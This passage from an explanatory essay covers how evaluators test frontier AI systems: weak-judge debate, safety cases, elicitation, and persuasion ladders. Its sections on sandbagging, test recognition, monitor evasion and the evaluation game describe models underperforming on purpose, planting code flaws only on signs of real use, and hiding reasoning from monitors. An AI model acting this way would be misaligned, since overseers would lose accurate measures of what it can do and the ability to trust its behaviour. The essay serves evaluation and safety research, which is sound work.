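*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the harder case, in which the judge sees everything, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One strong model wrote a solution and argued for it, while a critic decided whether to agree and gave its own reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic. The study scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct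 and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Solved by the strong model alone | Solved by the judge alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
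| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. The changes for the other two could easily be due to chance. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the difference, since the first pair has the smallest gap in the table and still gained 14 points (or 7.3 with a simpler prompt).

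Elasky and colleagues instead propose two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims rather than trust them. Neither condition held for the two pairs that gained nothing. Their judges checked much less once a critic was involved.

With only five pairs, this is only a plausible hypothesis. If it is right, an evaluator could test both conditions before relying on a debate. The evaluator could also save money by skipping the rebuttals, since a single critique worked about as well as a full debate. However, no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, so the experiment is evidence about honest mistakes but much weaker evidence about a strong model that tries to mislead the judge.

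Without a critic, models seem to be worst at judging answers to problems they can't solve. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took a strong model's answers to difficult questions and had another model insert errors. One error removed the condition from a database command, so that the command deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. A small model then tried to repair each answer twice, once with feedback explaining how to fix it and once without.

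The researchers picked cases where only the attempt with feedback had worked, and asked a larger model which answer was better. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could repair the error without help, but only 72.2% of the time when it needed the feedback too.

A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also often failed to prefer a corrected answer. When the larger model made the repairs and only the one made with feedback worked, the judge preferred the working repair just 54.6% of the time. This is better than a coin toss, because the judge could also declare a tie, which counted as a wrong answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the failures to a bias towards changes in style. When two answers differed only in the inserted error, the judge preferred the correct one at least 96.6% of the time.

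These results don't show that being unable to repair an error causes a model to misjudge it, since some errors may be harder both to repair and to notice. The researchers also relied on a model to decide which repairs had worked. Its agreement with human checkers was 0.81 on the inserted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was only 0.24 on complaints from real users, where the researchers found similar problems with the judge, so those results are much less reliable.

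The researchers had, however, given this model an explanation of how to fix each inserted error. Knowing what to look for apparently made a difficult judgement fairly easy. A good critic can give a judge the same help, as long as the judge uses it to check the answer.

### Where persuasion and deception fit

How well a weak evaluator can test a system depends on what the evaluator can recognise, and when.

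| Task | Can the evaluator list every option? | Recognise a winning option in advance? | Recognise success afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refuting the Jacobian conjecture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chess against a stronger player | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Cooling a house in the 11th century | No | Not if it relies on unknown physics | Yes |
| Persuasion | No | Sometimes | Usually |
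| Deception | No | Sometimes | Only with access to the truth |

A weaker evaluator can see whether an AI system persuaded a volunteer to sign a petition, but may not realise from reading the message beforehand that it will work, or understand afterwards why it did. Looking for familiar tricks may not help, since Akbulut and colleagues found that more frequent manipulation did not reliably change more minds.

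Evaluators can still investigate a method that they don't understand. They could remove one sentence from a message, send each version to a new group of volunteers, and see whether fewer people sign without it. If removing the sentence lowered the share who signed from 40% to 35%, they would need about 1,500 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This test is much harder to run on a conversation, because each reply depends on what the volunteer has just written.

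The method matters because the evaluator wants to know where else it would work. Suppose two systems win the same number of signatures, one by presenting good evidence and the other by befriending lonely people. The first may be no use to a fraudster with a false story, while the second might be very useful. Anyone who screens messages before they reach a bank official also has to recognise the method, because they have to stop a dangerous message before it has any effect.

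Deception is harder to recognise because of the unseen-success problem. In Mahran's terms, a good lie and an honest answer are in the same class for the judge, so the judge must give both the same verdict. A third party who knows the truth can tell them apart, but if nobody knows it, as when a system explains its own motives, adding judges who can't tell them apart either won't help. The evaluator needs evidence that the system doesn't control, and detectors that read a model's internal activity are not yet reliable enough to provide it.

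## From failed tests to a claim of inability

A developer that wants to release a system may have to show that the system can't cause a particular harm, such as talking bank staff into approving fraudulent transfers. Often the best evidence is a set of tests that the system failed. Developers can explain what they conclude from those failures in a *safety case*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The practice comes from industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following design rules was enough to ensure safety.

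*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares arguments that an AI system is safe with reasons to believe that a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be honest or in jail, or the head of the security firm may vouch for the diamond's safety. The simplest reason is that the robber is an infant. This corresponds to an *inability argument*, which claims that the system could not cause the harm even if nobody restrained it. An example is Google's judgement that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's critical level for manipulation.

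Clymer and colleagues break the argument into more steps, but it comes down to four premises about a test that the system failed:

1. The test task is no harder than the harm, so a system that can't do the task can't cause the harm.
2. Elicitation was adequate: the evaluator's prompts, tools and training brought out what the system can do.
3. The system tried to succeed.
4. Nothing that happens later will raise the system's ability enough to matter.

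The conclusion depends on all four premises. An evaluator who is 90% sure of each, and thinks they are independent, can be only 66% sure that they all hold. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the target at less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. A false premise does not by itself cause a disaster, but no evaluator could get near that target from failed tests alone. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues avoid numerical targets in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) because they think tying test results to a number would suggest a precision that nobody has yet.

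### A test no harder than the harm

Evaluators can't ask a system to commit a real fraud or build a real weapon, so they test it on a safer task that they believe the harm would also require. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that makes money online and uses it to run more copies of itself. Their safer task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. If the system can't open the account, it probably can't run a business.

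It might, however, make money in a way that needs no such account. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that the argument holds only if success on the task is *necessary* for the harm, so one unanticipated route breaks it. They think evaluators who understand the possible attacks as well as criminals do might be able to justify this premise for misuse by people. They see no clear way to justify it for a system acting on its own, which might find a route that no human would take.

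Goemans and colleagues offer a partial reply in their template, which covers hacking. Developers should start with the attacks that need the least skill, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. People of known skill should take the same tests, so that the developer can tell whether a system with a given score would lift a novice to the level of, say, a cybersecurity apprentice. After release, the developer has to watch for new kinds of attack that nobody can test for and be ready to take the system offline. Goemans and colleagues admit that the harm might come too fast for this, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Evaluators may also be tempted to choose tasks that the system does badly.

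The reply is fairly good for criminals who use familiar methods, and much weaker for a system that looks for its own.

Evaluators can misjudge which harm from persuasion is easiest to cause. They may picture a system wearing down one guarded official and overlook mass fraud. If 300 volunteers in a test all refuse to donate, the system's success rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, which would mean up to 1,000 victims among 100,000 people. Even if the volunteers are no harder to persuade than the victims, mass fraud can cause harm at a success rate too low for a test of that size to detect.

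### The elicitation gap

The hacking tests in CyberSecEval 2 include buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data beyond the memory a program has reserved for it. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. Project Naptime then gave the same model better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, the model then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. If the flaws were equally difficult, the jump from 5% to 71% equals 3.8 units on the scale of item response theory, about the same as a rise in success rate from 50% to 98%.

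METR's guidelines for elicitation try to reduce such gaps by sorting a system's failures into three groups:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix. The software may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds or submitted its answer without checking it. The evaluator fixes the problem or counts the attempt as a success.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept. The evaluator tries to remove them on practice tasks, and lets any that remain on the final test count against the model.
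- **Trade-offs** have a fix that might cause trouble on other tasks. For example, a model may check its work so carefully that it runs out of time.

By this standard, the refusals that lowered Claude Fable 5.1's scores on manipulation tests were spurious. METR also suggests that if a system often fails even easy tasks, the elicitation was probably poor. It recommends that evaluators finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and that ideally another team later tries to prove them wrong. An honest team might have signed this declaration when GPT-4 Turbo was still at 5%. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses, and had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it wrote them.

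Outside testers can also measure the wrong model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes how the public version of Claude Fable 5 passes requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. A tester who ignored the notice would record Opus 4.8's failures as Fable's.

Training a system on the task gives an evaluator stronger evidence than prompting alone. Testers do some of the tasks themselves, train the system on records of their successes, and then test it on new tasks of the same kind. This should remove most refusals and misunderstandings of the format. Clymer and colleagues consider continued failure strong evidence that the system can't do the task, at least by the methods in the demonstrations. They consider failure after training by reward less conclusive, because rewards reinforce what a system already does and don't directly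 make it explore intelligently.

In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) explain that the demonstrations have to suit the system and be at least as good as its own best work. Suppose a system is mediocre at solving physics problems with equations but excellent at simulating them on a computer. If all the demonstrations use equations, the training may steer the system away from its best method, and the evaluator will underestimate it.

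Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody has demonstrations to train a system on for abilities beyond any human's. Persuasion is a partial exception, because an evaluator can instead train a system on how many signatures it wins. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a reward model in a similar way to pick the most promising replies, but it could choose only from those the language model had written. If none of the candidate replies uses a far better method, the evaluator will never find out that the system could have used one.

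### A system that may not be trying

In the petition example, one failure cut the chance that the system was far above any human from 33% to 3%. This assumes the system was trying to succeed. If a system that capable fails on purpose nine times in ten, its success rate falls from 95% to 9.5%, and one failure instead raises the chance slightly, to 37%.

| Result | Does a far-superhuman system try? | Below human | Expert | Far above human |
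|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | Always | 59% | 38% | 3% |
| One failure | One time in ten | 39% | 24% | 37% |
| Ten failures | Always | 99% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| Ten failures | One time in ten | 62% | 1% | 38% |

Repeating the test barely helps. Ten failures nearly rule out an expert who was trying, but the far-superhuman system is still about as likely as it was after one failure.

Even if such behaviour is improbable, an evaluator can't be much more confident in the system's inability than in its effort. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a far-superhuman system would fail on purpose in this way, and that otherwise it would always try. After ten failures, the chance that the system is far above human level is about 0.6%, nearly all of it from the possibility that it was not trying.

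A system with goals of its own could have a good reason to fail. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models a system that gains from doing dangerous things. During a test of 50 rounds, each dangerous act adds to a score, and the evaluator shuts the system down if the score reaches a limit. If the system survives, it can do as it likes afterwards. Its best strategy is to hold back during the test, and it will give up more the longer it expects to be free afterwards.

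There is some evidence of this behaviour in real models. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged in tests to avoid losing capabilities that would help it reach a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions strongly affected how deceptive it was, so the tests are better evidence that GPT-5 can reason this way than that it often would in ordinary use.

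### The evaluation game

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out what clean tests prove about a system that plans around them. In its example, a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a coding assistant wants to plant security flaws in the code it writes. The developer runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant for 10,000 real tasks only if it plants no flaws in the tests. The same reasoning applies to a test of ability if "planting a flaw" is replaced with "showing a dangerous skill".

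**Fixed behaviour.** Suppose a malicious assistant plants a flaw in 1% of tasks whatever the circumstances. It would pass all of 1,000 tests about once in 23,000 attempts. If the odds that the assistant is malicious were even before testing, clean results cut them to less than 1 in 20,000.

**Recognisable tests.** This reasoning fails if the assistant can tell tests from real tasks. It would behave perfectly in the tests and plant flaws afterwards, so clean results would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds would stay even. Failures would then set no upper bound on the system's ability, though a success would still set a lower bound.

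**Indistinguishable tests.** Suppose the assistant can't tell tests from real tasks and doesn't remember earlier tasks, so it has to choose a single rate of planting flaws for both. A high rate would get it caught, and a very low one would plant few flaws. If it cares only about planting flaws, its best rate is about one in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of getting through the tests, and if it does, it plants about ten flaws. Clean results lower the developer's belief that it is malicious from 50% to 27%, which is useful but still far above 1 in 20,000.

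If the developer doubled the number of tests, the assistant would halve the rate at which it plants flaws and still escape detection 37% of the time, but it would plant only five flaws. If it valued an honestly completed task even a thousandth as much as a planted flaw, its best strategy would be to plant none. Tests that a system can't recognise may therefore discourage bad behaviour more than they reveal it.

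**Signs of real use.** Running more tests does not help if a few real tasks contain something that could not appear in a test, and the tests contain no giveaways of their own. The assistant can then behave perfectly until it sees such a sign of real use. If 1% of real tasks contain one, it will plant about 100 flaws, and no test will catch it. More tests do help if tests are often recognizable as tests but real tasks are rarely recognizable as real. The assistant's best opportunity to plant a flaw is then a task that looks ordinary, and since some tests look ordinary too, running more of them makes the developer more likely to catch it.

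Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating these simple models as descriptions of real systems. The models also assume that the developer recognises every planted flaw, whereas a capable assistant would prefer flaws the developer can't spot. The models are still good evidence against the common belief that more tests must help.

How far the game applies depends on how well real systems recognise tests, and they seem to be getting better at it. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. Its internal activity also seems largely to distinguish tests from real use, although this has affected its behaviour only modestly so far. Anthropic withheld the full results of some tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a chance to commit blackmail or attempt murder in imaginary scenarios. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Willison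 (2025), the model had recognised the scenarios as tests so often that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real ones.

Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated its account of the alignment tests. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because of OpenAI's findings about the model's awareness of tests. The alignment tests examine behaviour, but a system that recognises them could presumably recognise a test of ability too.

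### Catching deliberate failure

Balesni and colleagues suggest defending the premise that a system tried by showing that it is incapable of sandbagging, monitoring it for signs that it intends to, or taking steps to prevent sandbagging.

OpenAI's results make it hard to argue that the leading models are incapable of underperforming on purpose without being caught. When the company told GPT-6 Astra to underperform and evade the monitors reading its written reasoning, the monitors did not detect it. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write anything incriminating. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The findings therefore concern the model's ability to evade monitoring rather than its tendency to do so.

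They also make it less reassuring when a monitor finds nothing. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging. This is good evidence against clumsy or open sandbagging, but it counts against careful sandbagging only if the monitoring would have caught it.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, measured how well people can detect deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a second team had to work out which. The second team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It missed one of the two underperforming models and accused all three honest ones, so it classified only one model correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 if it had tossed a coin for each.

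The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and correctly classified two of the five. Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both models that had been holding back. But it also improved some of the honest models, so the team still couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart.

To argue that a system is unable to do a task, evaluators need to know the best performance that anyone can get from it. The training brought that out whether or not the model had been sandbagging, so evaluators don't need to tell the two cases apart. This is the most encouraging result so far for the premise that a system tried, but it has important limits. The researchers had built models to underperform, and a system with its own reasons to fail might be harder to correct. Both underperforming models came from the same original model, and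 all the tasks had clear right answers. Training on other tasks, where the models had not been holding back, did not work.

An evaluator testing persuasion would therefore need good demonstrations of it. A conversation in which a skilled human persuades someone might be enough to make a system try, but the system might also learn from it to persuade only as well as that human.

**Scores below chance.** Neuropsychologists can also detect people who fake memory loss by asking questions with two possible answers. Someone who remembers nothing would get about half of them right by guessing. A person who gets only 35 out of 100 right has almost certainly recognised the correct answers and avoided them, because someone guessing would do that badly less than once in 500 tests.

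In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small language models to underperform on 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would give a score of 10%. No model scored below that in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two models mostly ignored the instruction. The third changed many of its answers, but it favoured certain letters regardless of which answer was correct, so it still got some right by luck.

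When Cacioli asked for the *least likely* answer instead, the two models that had ignored the earlier instruction scored as low as 2.4% and 3%. They could avoid correct answers, but did not do so when told to underperform. Cacioli suggests that evaluators of models this small look for unusual patterns in the letters chosen. A more capable model might avoid correct answers systematically and so reveal that it was underperforming, or it might realise that it should score exactly 10%. Scores below chance are rare even among people who are faking, so a score at or above chance should not reassure an evaluator.

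The nearest equivalent in a persuasion test is the share of people who sign a petition when nobody tries to persuade them. If that share is 20%, a system trying to look ineffective would aim for 20%. If only 10% sign after talking to the system, it may be driving them away on purpose, or it may be annoying them unintentionally.

Dyer and colleagues propose a statistical test that uses only how a system's scores change over time. In their simulations with a generous limit on the danger score, the system performed at full strength for roughly the first five to ten rounds and then held back. A lack of ability would not explain a drop at that point. With a stricter limit, the system held back sooner, which leaves the evaluator with less evidence.

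Developers can also compare a model with smaller or older ones. Balesni and colleagues recommend an investigation if a dangerous ability suddenly stops improving as models get larger. By that standard, Google had some reason to investigate further when Gemini 3 Pro was not detectably more manipulative than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the study's wide margins of error are a simpler explanation for that result than sandbagging.

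### Abilities that grow after the test

Even a perfect test measures a system only as it was when tested. After release, users will find better prompts and build better tools, and the developer may train the system further. Systems can also learn from their conversations. Clymer and colleagues imagine one that can't help anyone make a biological weapon until further training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors lets it infer the missing steps. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can retrain the model, and the developer can't undo the release.

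The usual reply is to leave a *margin of safety*. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the system on easier versions of the dangerous task. If it can do only much easier versions, a moderate improvement won't make it dangerous.

The margin may have to be very large. Suppose a developer wants the system's chance of success on the dangerous task to stay at or below 1%, even after an improvement as big as GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71%. In the simple formula from item response theory, the task must be 4.6 units above the system's ability after the improvement, which means 8.4 units above it before. Systems six units and 8.4 units below the task would both fail it almost every time, so the evaluator needs easier tasks of known difficulty to tell them apart. Such tasks are hard to find in persuasion.

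Safety cases can also expire. In the example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding, and for further training with up to 10% of the original training's computing power. Once the system has used up that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case. Goemans and colleagues would add a plan for monitoring new threats and revising the argument when they appear.

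Such plans are harder to follow when a company doesn't control the model it uses. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, contrast AI with traditional engineering, where a safety argument largely stays the same until the next design change or certification. A company that builds its product on somebody else's model may not know when the design has changed.

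Some systems eventually become too capable for an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues think the argument can be strong for weak systems, but rate it poorly for more powerful ones. A system that could do half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. This has already happened with hacking. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has judged to reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability, so the company relies on safeguards, monitoring and the model's behaviour instead of an inability argument.

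### Can tests set an upper bound?

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have seen a system's best performance, so a failed test is not strong evidence that the system lacks an ability. They don't think more thorough testing of the same kind can solve this.

Researchers who develop safety cases accept much of this. Balesni and colleagues say that many of the assumptions their arguments require have not yet been confidently satisfied, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge their template does not guarantee safety. But they think a developer can justify a claim of inability for a particular use and a limited time. The developer has to state each assumption, give evidence for it, list what could defeat it and let outsiders examine the result.

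Barnett and Thiergart's position is too strong as a general rule. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of a system that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and hardly anyone would object. Tests can support an upper bound on GPT-2's ability because it fails even at tasks far easier than the dangerous ones, and because nobody has found a way to make it much better. Barnett and Thiergart's position is much more convincing for a system close to the evaluator's own level or above it. Demonstrations good enough to train such a system may not exist, and the system is more likely to recognise a test.

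How much evaluators must get out of the system also depends on the type of harm. If the worry is misuse, they need to get only as much out of it as criminals could. Evaluators may have advantages over criminals, such as access to a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could do this in principle, but they think current evaluations fall short and that well-resourced states might match the evaluators. If the worry is a system acting on its own, evaluators must get as much out of the system as it can get out of itself, and they have no way of knowing whether they have.

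The two sides are also closer on policy than their dispute suggests. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, which is much of what a safety case involves. They also want development halted if outside experts find the justifications inadequate. Buhl and colleagues likewise treat a system as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case that it is safe.

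Writing down an assumption helps critics challenge it, but doesn't make it more likely to be true. For persuasion, a developer might be able to defend the claim that ordinary fraudsters won't get much more out of a system over the next few months than its evaluators did, but nobody can yet defend that claim about a system that recognises tests and has a reason to fail them.

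## Graded opponents and extrapolation to stronger systems

A safety margin needs tasks of known difficulty, and persuasion has no ready supply of them. An evaluator can make a rough substitute by keeping the request the same and changing the people who receive it. Suppose the tested system plays a customer who wants a bank to approve a payment that breaks its rules. Volunteers play the bank's staff, and the evaluator assigns them at random to five groups, which form a ladder of resistance:

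1. **Uninterested** volunteers read the rules and get the same fee whatever they decide.
2. **Forewarned** volunteers also learn that some customers will try to get improper payments approved.
3. **Paid** volunteers get the same warning and lose a £50 bonus if they approve an improper payment.
4. **Trained** volunteers have the warning and the bonus, and have spent a day practising against known tricks.
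5. **Assisted** volunteers have all of this, plus a language model that checks each message against the bank's records.

Some of the payments should be legitimate, and refusing those should cost volunteers the bonus too. Otherwise they could keep it by refusing everything.

The order of the rungs is a guess until somebody measures it. Warnings made no difference in the conspiracy-theory experiments that David Rand described, so forewarned volunteers may be no harder to persuade than uninterested ones. The evaluator therefore needs persuaders of known ability to try every rung first. Companies already hire professionals to test their staff by posing as fraudsters, and they would be a good choice.

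The evaluator should report the success rate at each rung, because systems with the same average can differ greatly at the hardest rungs. Suppose one system succeeds with 90%, 70%, 30%, 10% and 0% of volunteers as the rungs get harder, while another succeeds with 40% at every rung. Both average 40%, but the second is a far greater danger to a well-defended bank.

The difficulty of the first four rungs is limited by how resistant people can become. The assisted rung can get harder as AI improves, because a better assistant will catch more false claims. But an assistant built on the tested system might miss what the volunteer misses, or be persuaded too.

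### Ratings from contests

Chess players also need to measure ability when the only tasks available are opponents. The Elo system gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give an even chance. A lead of 400 points means about 91% expected wins, and a lead of 800 means about 99%.

This is the logistic formula from item response theory in different units, with the opponent's rating as the difficulty. A lead of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by 10, while one unit on the earlier scale multiplies them by about 2.7, so one unit equals about 174 points. An opponent 1,040 points too weak is as uninformative as an item six units too easy.

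Ratings have a ceiling for the same reason that tests do. If a system wins all 100 games against the strongest available opponent, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the system is at least 600 rating points stronger. But the results put no upper bound on its lead, because they would be about as likely with a lead of 2,000 points as with one of 10,000.

A rating that changes after every game can hide this. Suppose each game changes a player's rating by 20 times the difference between the actual and expected result. A win over an opponent 400 points weaker then adds 1.8 points, and a win over one 800 points weaker adds only 0.2. An unbeaten system's rating will seem to settle only because its wins now provide little information about its strength.

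In persuasion, each model needs separate ratings as a persuader and as a target. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025) tested nine small models in both roles. Mistral Nemo and Phi-3 mini were among the three best persuaders but also the two easiest to persuade.

Ratings also assume that a player who beats a strong opponent will usually beat a weaker one. Suppose A beats B three times in four, B beats C three times in four, and C beats A three times in four. All three get the same rating, so the formula wrongly predicts an even chance in every match. Results like these are *non-transitive*, and more games won't improve the predictions.

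Persuasion could easily produce the same problem. A system that relies on evidence might do well with accountants and badly with lonely people, while one that relies on friendship might do the opposite. The two could have equal ratings, although neither has an even chance with either group.

The order of the targets, from least to most easily persuaded, can also change with the length of the conversation. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 argued for claims that other models rated from 1 to 7. After one round, Llama 3.1 8B had moved 0.23 points towards the claim and Qwen2.5 7B 0.71. After three rounds, Llama had moved 1.27 points and Qwen 1.06. An evaluator who ranked these two targets using single messages would get the wrong order for three-round conversations.

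Evaluators can guard against this by publishing the result for every pairing as well as the ratings. They can also calculate the ratings without some of the pairings, then check whether the ratings predict the results of those pairings.

### Whether the persuader or the target matters more

Cheng and You varied the persuader and the target separately. The table gives the range of average opinion change on their seven-point scale.

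| What varied | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader (seven models, same target) | 0.01 to 0.23 | 0.23 to 1.27 |
| Target (three models, same persuader) | 0.23 to 1.48 | 1.06 to 1.81 |

After one round, the choice of target made much more difference than the choice of persuader, but after three, the persuader mattered somewhat more. A short test may give a strong persuader too little chance to use its ability. But all seven persuaders faced Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly responded to single messages from any persuader, so their results had little room to differ.

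In a larger experiment, influence depended more on the model being persuaded than on the model persuading it. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, gave seven open models tasks such as deciding whether a remark was sarcastic. When two models disagreed, one (the target) saw the answer and explanation of the other (the persuader) and then answered again. The researchers scored influence from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the target always changed its answer). Average scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 across targets and 0.10 across persuaders.

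Larger models were more persuasive on average, but this advantage disappeared when the two models in a pair differed in size. The most confident models, meaning those that answered most consistently on their own, tended to be the easiest to persuade.

However, the persuaders in this experiment wrote their explanations before being told that another model disagreed, so they were not trying to persuade anyone. The results therefore show how much models defer to each other's answers, and may greatly understate how much a persuader's ability matters when it is trying to persuade.

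Laustsen and colleagues also found that a small change in the setup could reverse which model was more resistant. When Qwen 72B could see its own earlier answer, Llama 70B's influence on it was only 0.13. When it couldn't, that influence rose to 0.76. Qwen's influence on Llama was 0.53 either way. An evaluator who uses models as graded opponents has to keep details like this the same in every test.

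Roy compared four sizes of one model, Qwen 1.5, from 1.8 billion to 14 billion parameters. The target model gave its view of propaganda statements before and after reading another model's argument. A larger persuader made little difference and sometimes did slightly worse. The target's size mattered much more. The 7-billion model changed its views most, and the 14-billion model hardly changed them. Roy's measure counts any change of view, even one away from the persuader's position, so it measures influence better than it measures successful persuasion. The 14-billion model's resistance was partly specific to persuaders from its own family, since it ranked only fourth of the nine models for resistance when Roy included other persuaders.

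More capable models behave in more complicated ways. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one model ask another, the reviewer, to approve something that the rules gave grounds to reject, such as code with a security flaw. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B or GPT-5.4 mini. They told the first model to persuade, deceive or coerce the reviewer. For coercion, the first model had tools that could penalize the reviewer or put a named person at risk. They ran 100 conversations for each combination of models, scenario and method.

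| Instruction | Rise in approvals, all conversations | Rise in approvals, only where the model followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 31 points | 36 points |
| Persuade | 19 points | 18 points |
| Coerce | 6 points | 15 points |

The two figures for coercion differ mainly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce 95% of the time, so the lower figure partly reflects its tendency to refuse. All the figures somewhat overstate skill, because these models could try again after a rejection and the comparison models could not. The methods also overlapped, since models told to persuade honestly made a false claim in 57% of conversations.

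Smith and colleagues found no clear ranking of the persuaders. When two models negotiated a meeting time, the outcome depended heavily on the target. As a target, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to offer a compromise, which the persuader turned down, and the persuader did worse than usual in five of six pairings with it. The persuader mattered a great deal in another test, in which a model tried to steer a fellow AI researcher towards an unproductive idea. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the share of changed research plans by more than 62 percentage points against a copy of itself, while GPT-5.4 had little or no detectable effect.

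An evaluator therefore can't assume that one party's strength always matters more, or use the same ladder for every method. The reviewers usually pointed out a threat and set it aside, and never cited one as a reason for approving a request, but false claims often worked on them. A target near the top of a ladder for coercion might be near the bottom of one for deception.

### How oversight changes with the gap

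In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well weaker models can supervise stronger ones. They had models play games in which an attacker tried to defeat an overseer, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. They then compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

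They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play at all, then rise, then flatten again once it played perfectly. This pattern held in a simple counting game where players take turns adding one to four to a total, and whoever says "21" first wins. Once models had found the winning strategy, further ability could not improve their results.

| Game | Attacker's aim | Effect of a higher general rating | Overseer's estimated success at a 400-point gap |
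|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid being identified as the killer | Both roles improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win a judge over to an assigned answer | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful flaw in a program | Both roles improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Overseers improve, attackers do not | 9.4% |

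Greater ability helped overseers more than attackers in three of the four games, but oversight was still unreliable. Even the success rate in debate is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Engels and colleagues predicted these rates by assuming that the fitted lines would continue without flattening, and that models of intermediate strength could help supervise the strongest one wherever this improved the odds.

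Some of the lines may not measure what an evaluator wants to know. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because more of their flaws worked, but they were no better at hiding the flaws that worked. Extending their line would predict programming skill more than skill at deception. In Wargames, all the attackers tried similar plans, which may be why the stronger ones did no better. A system that thought of a different plan could win much more often than you would expect from the flat line.

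### Predicting a stronger system from weaker ones

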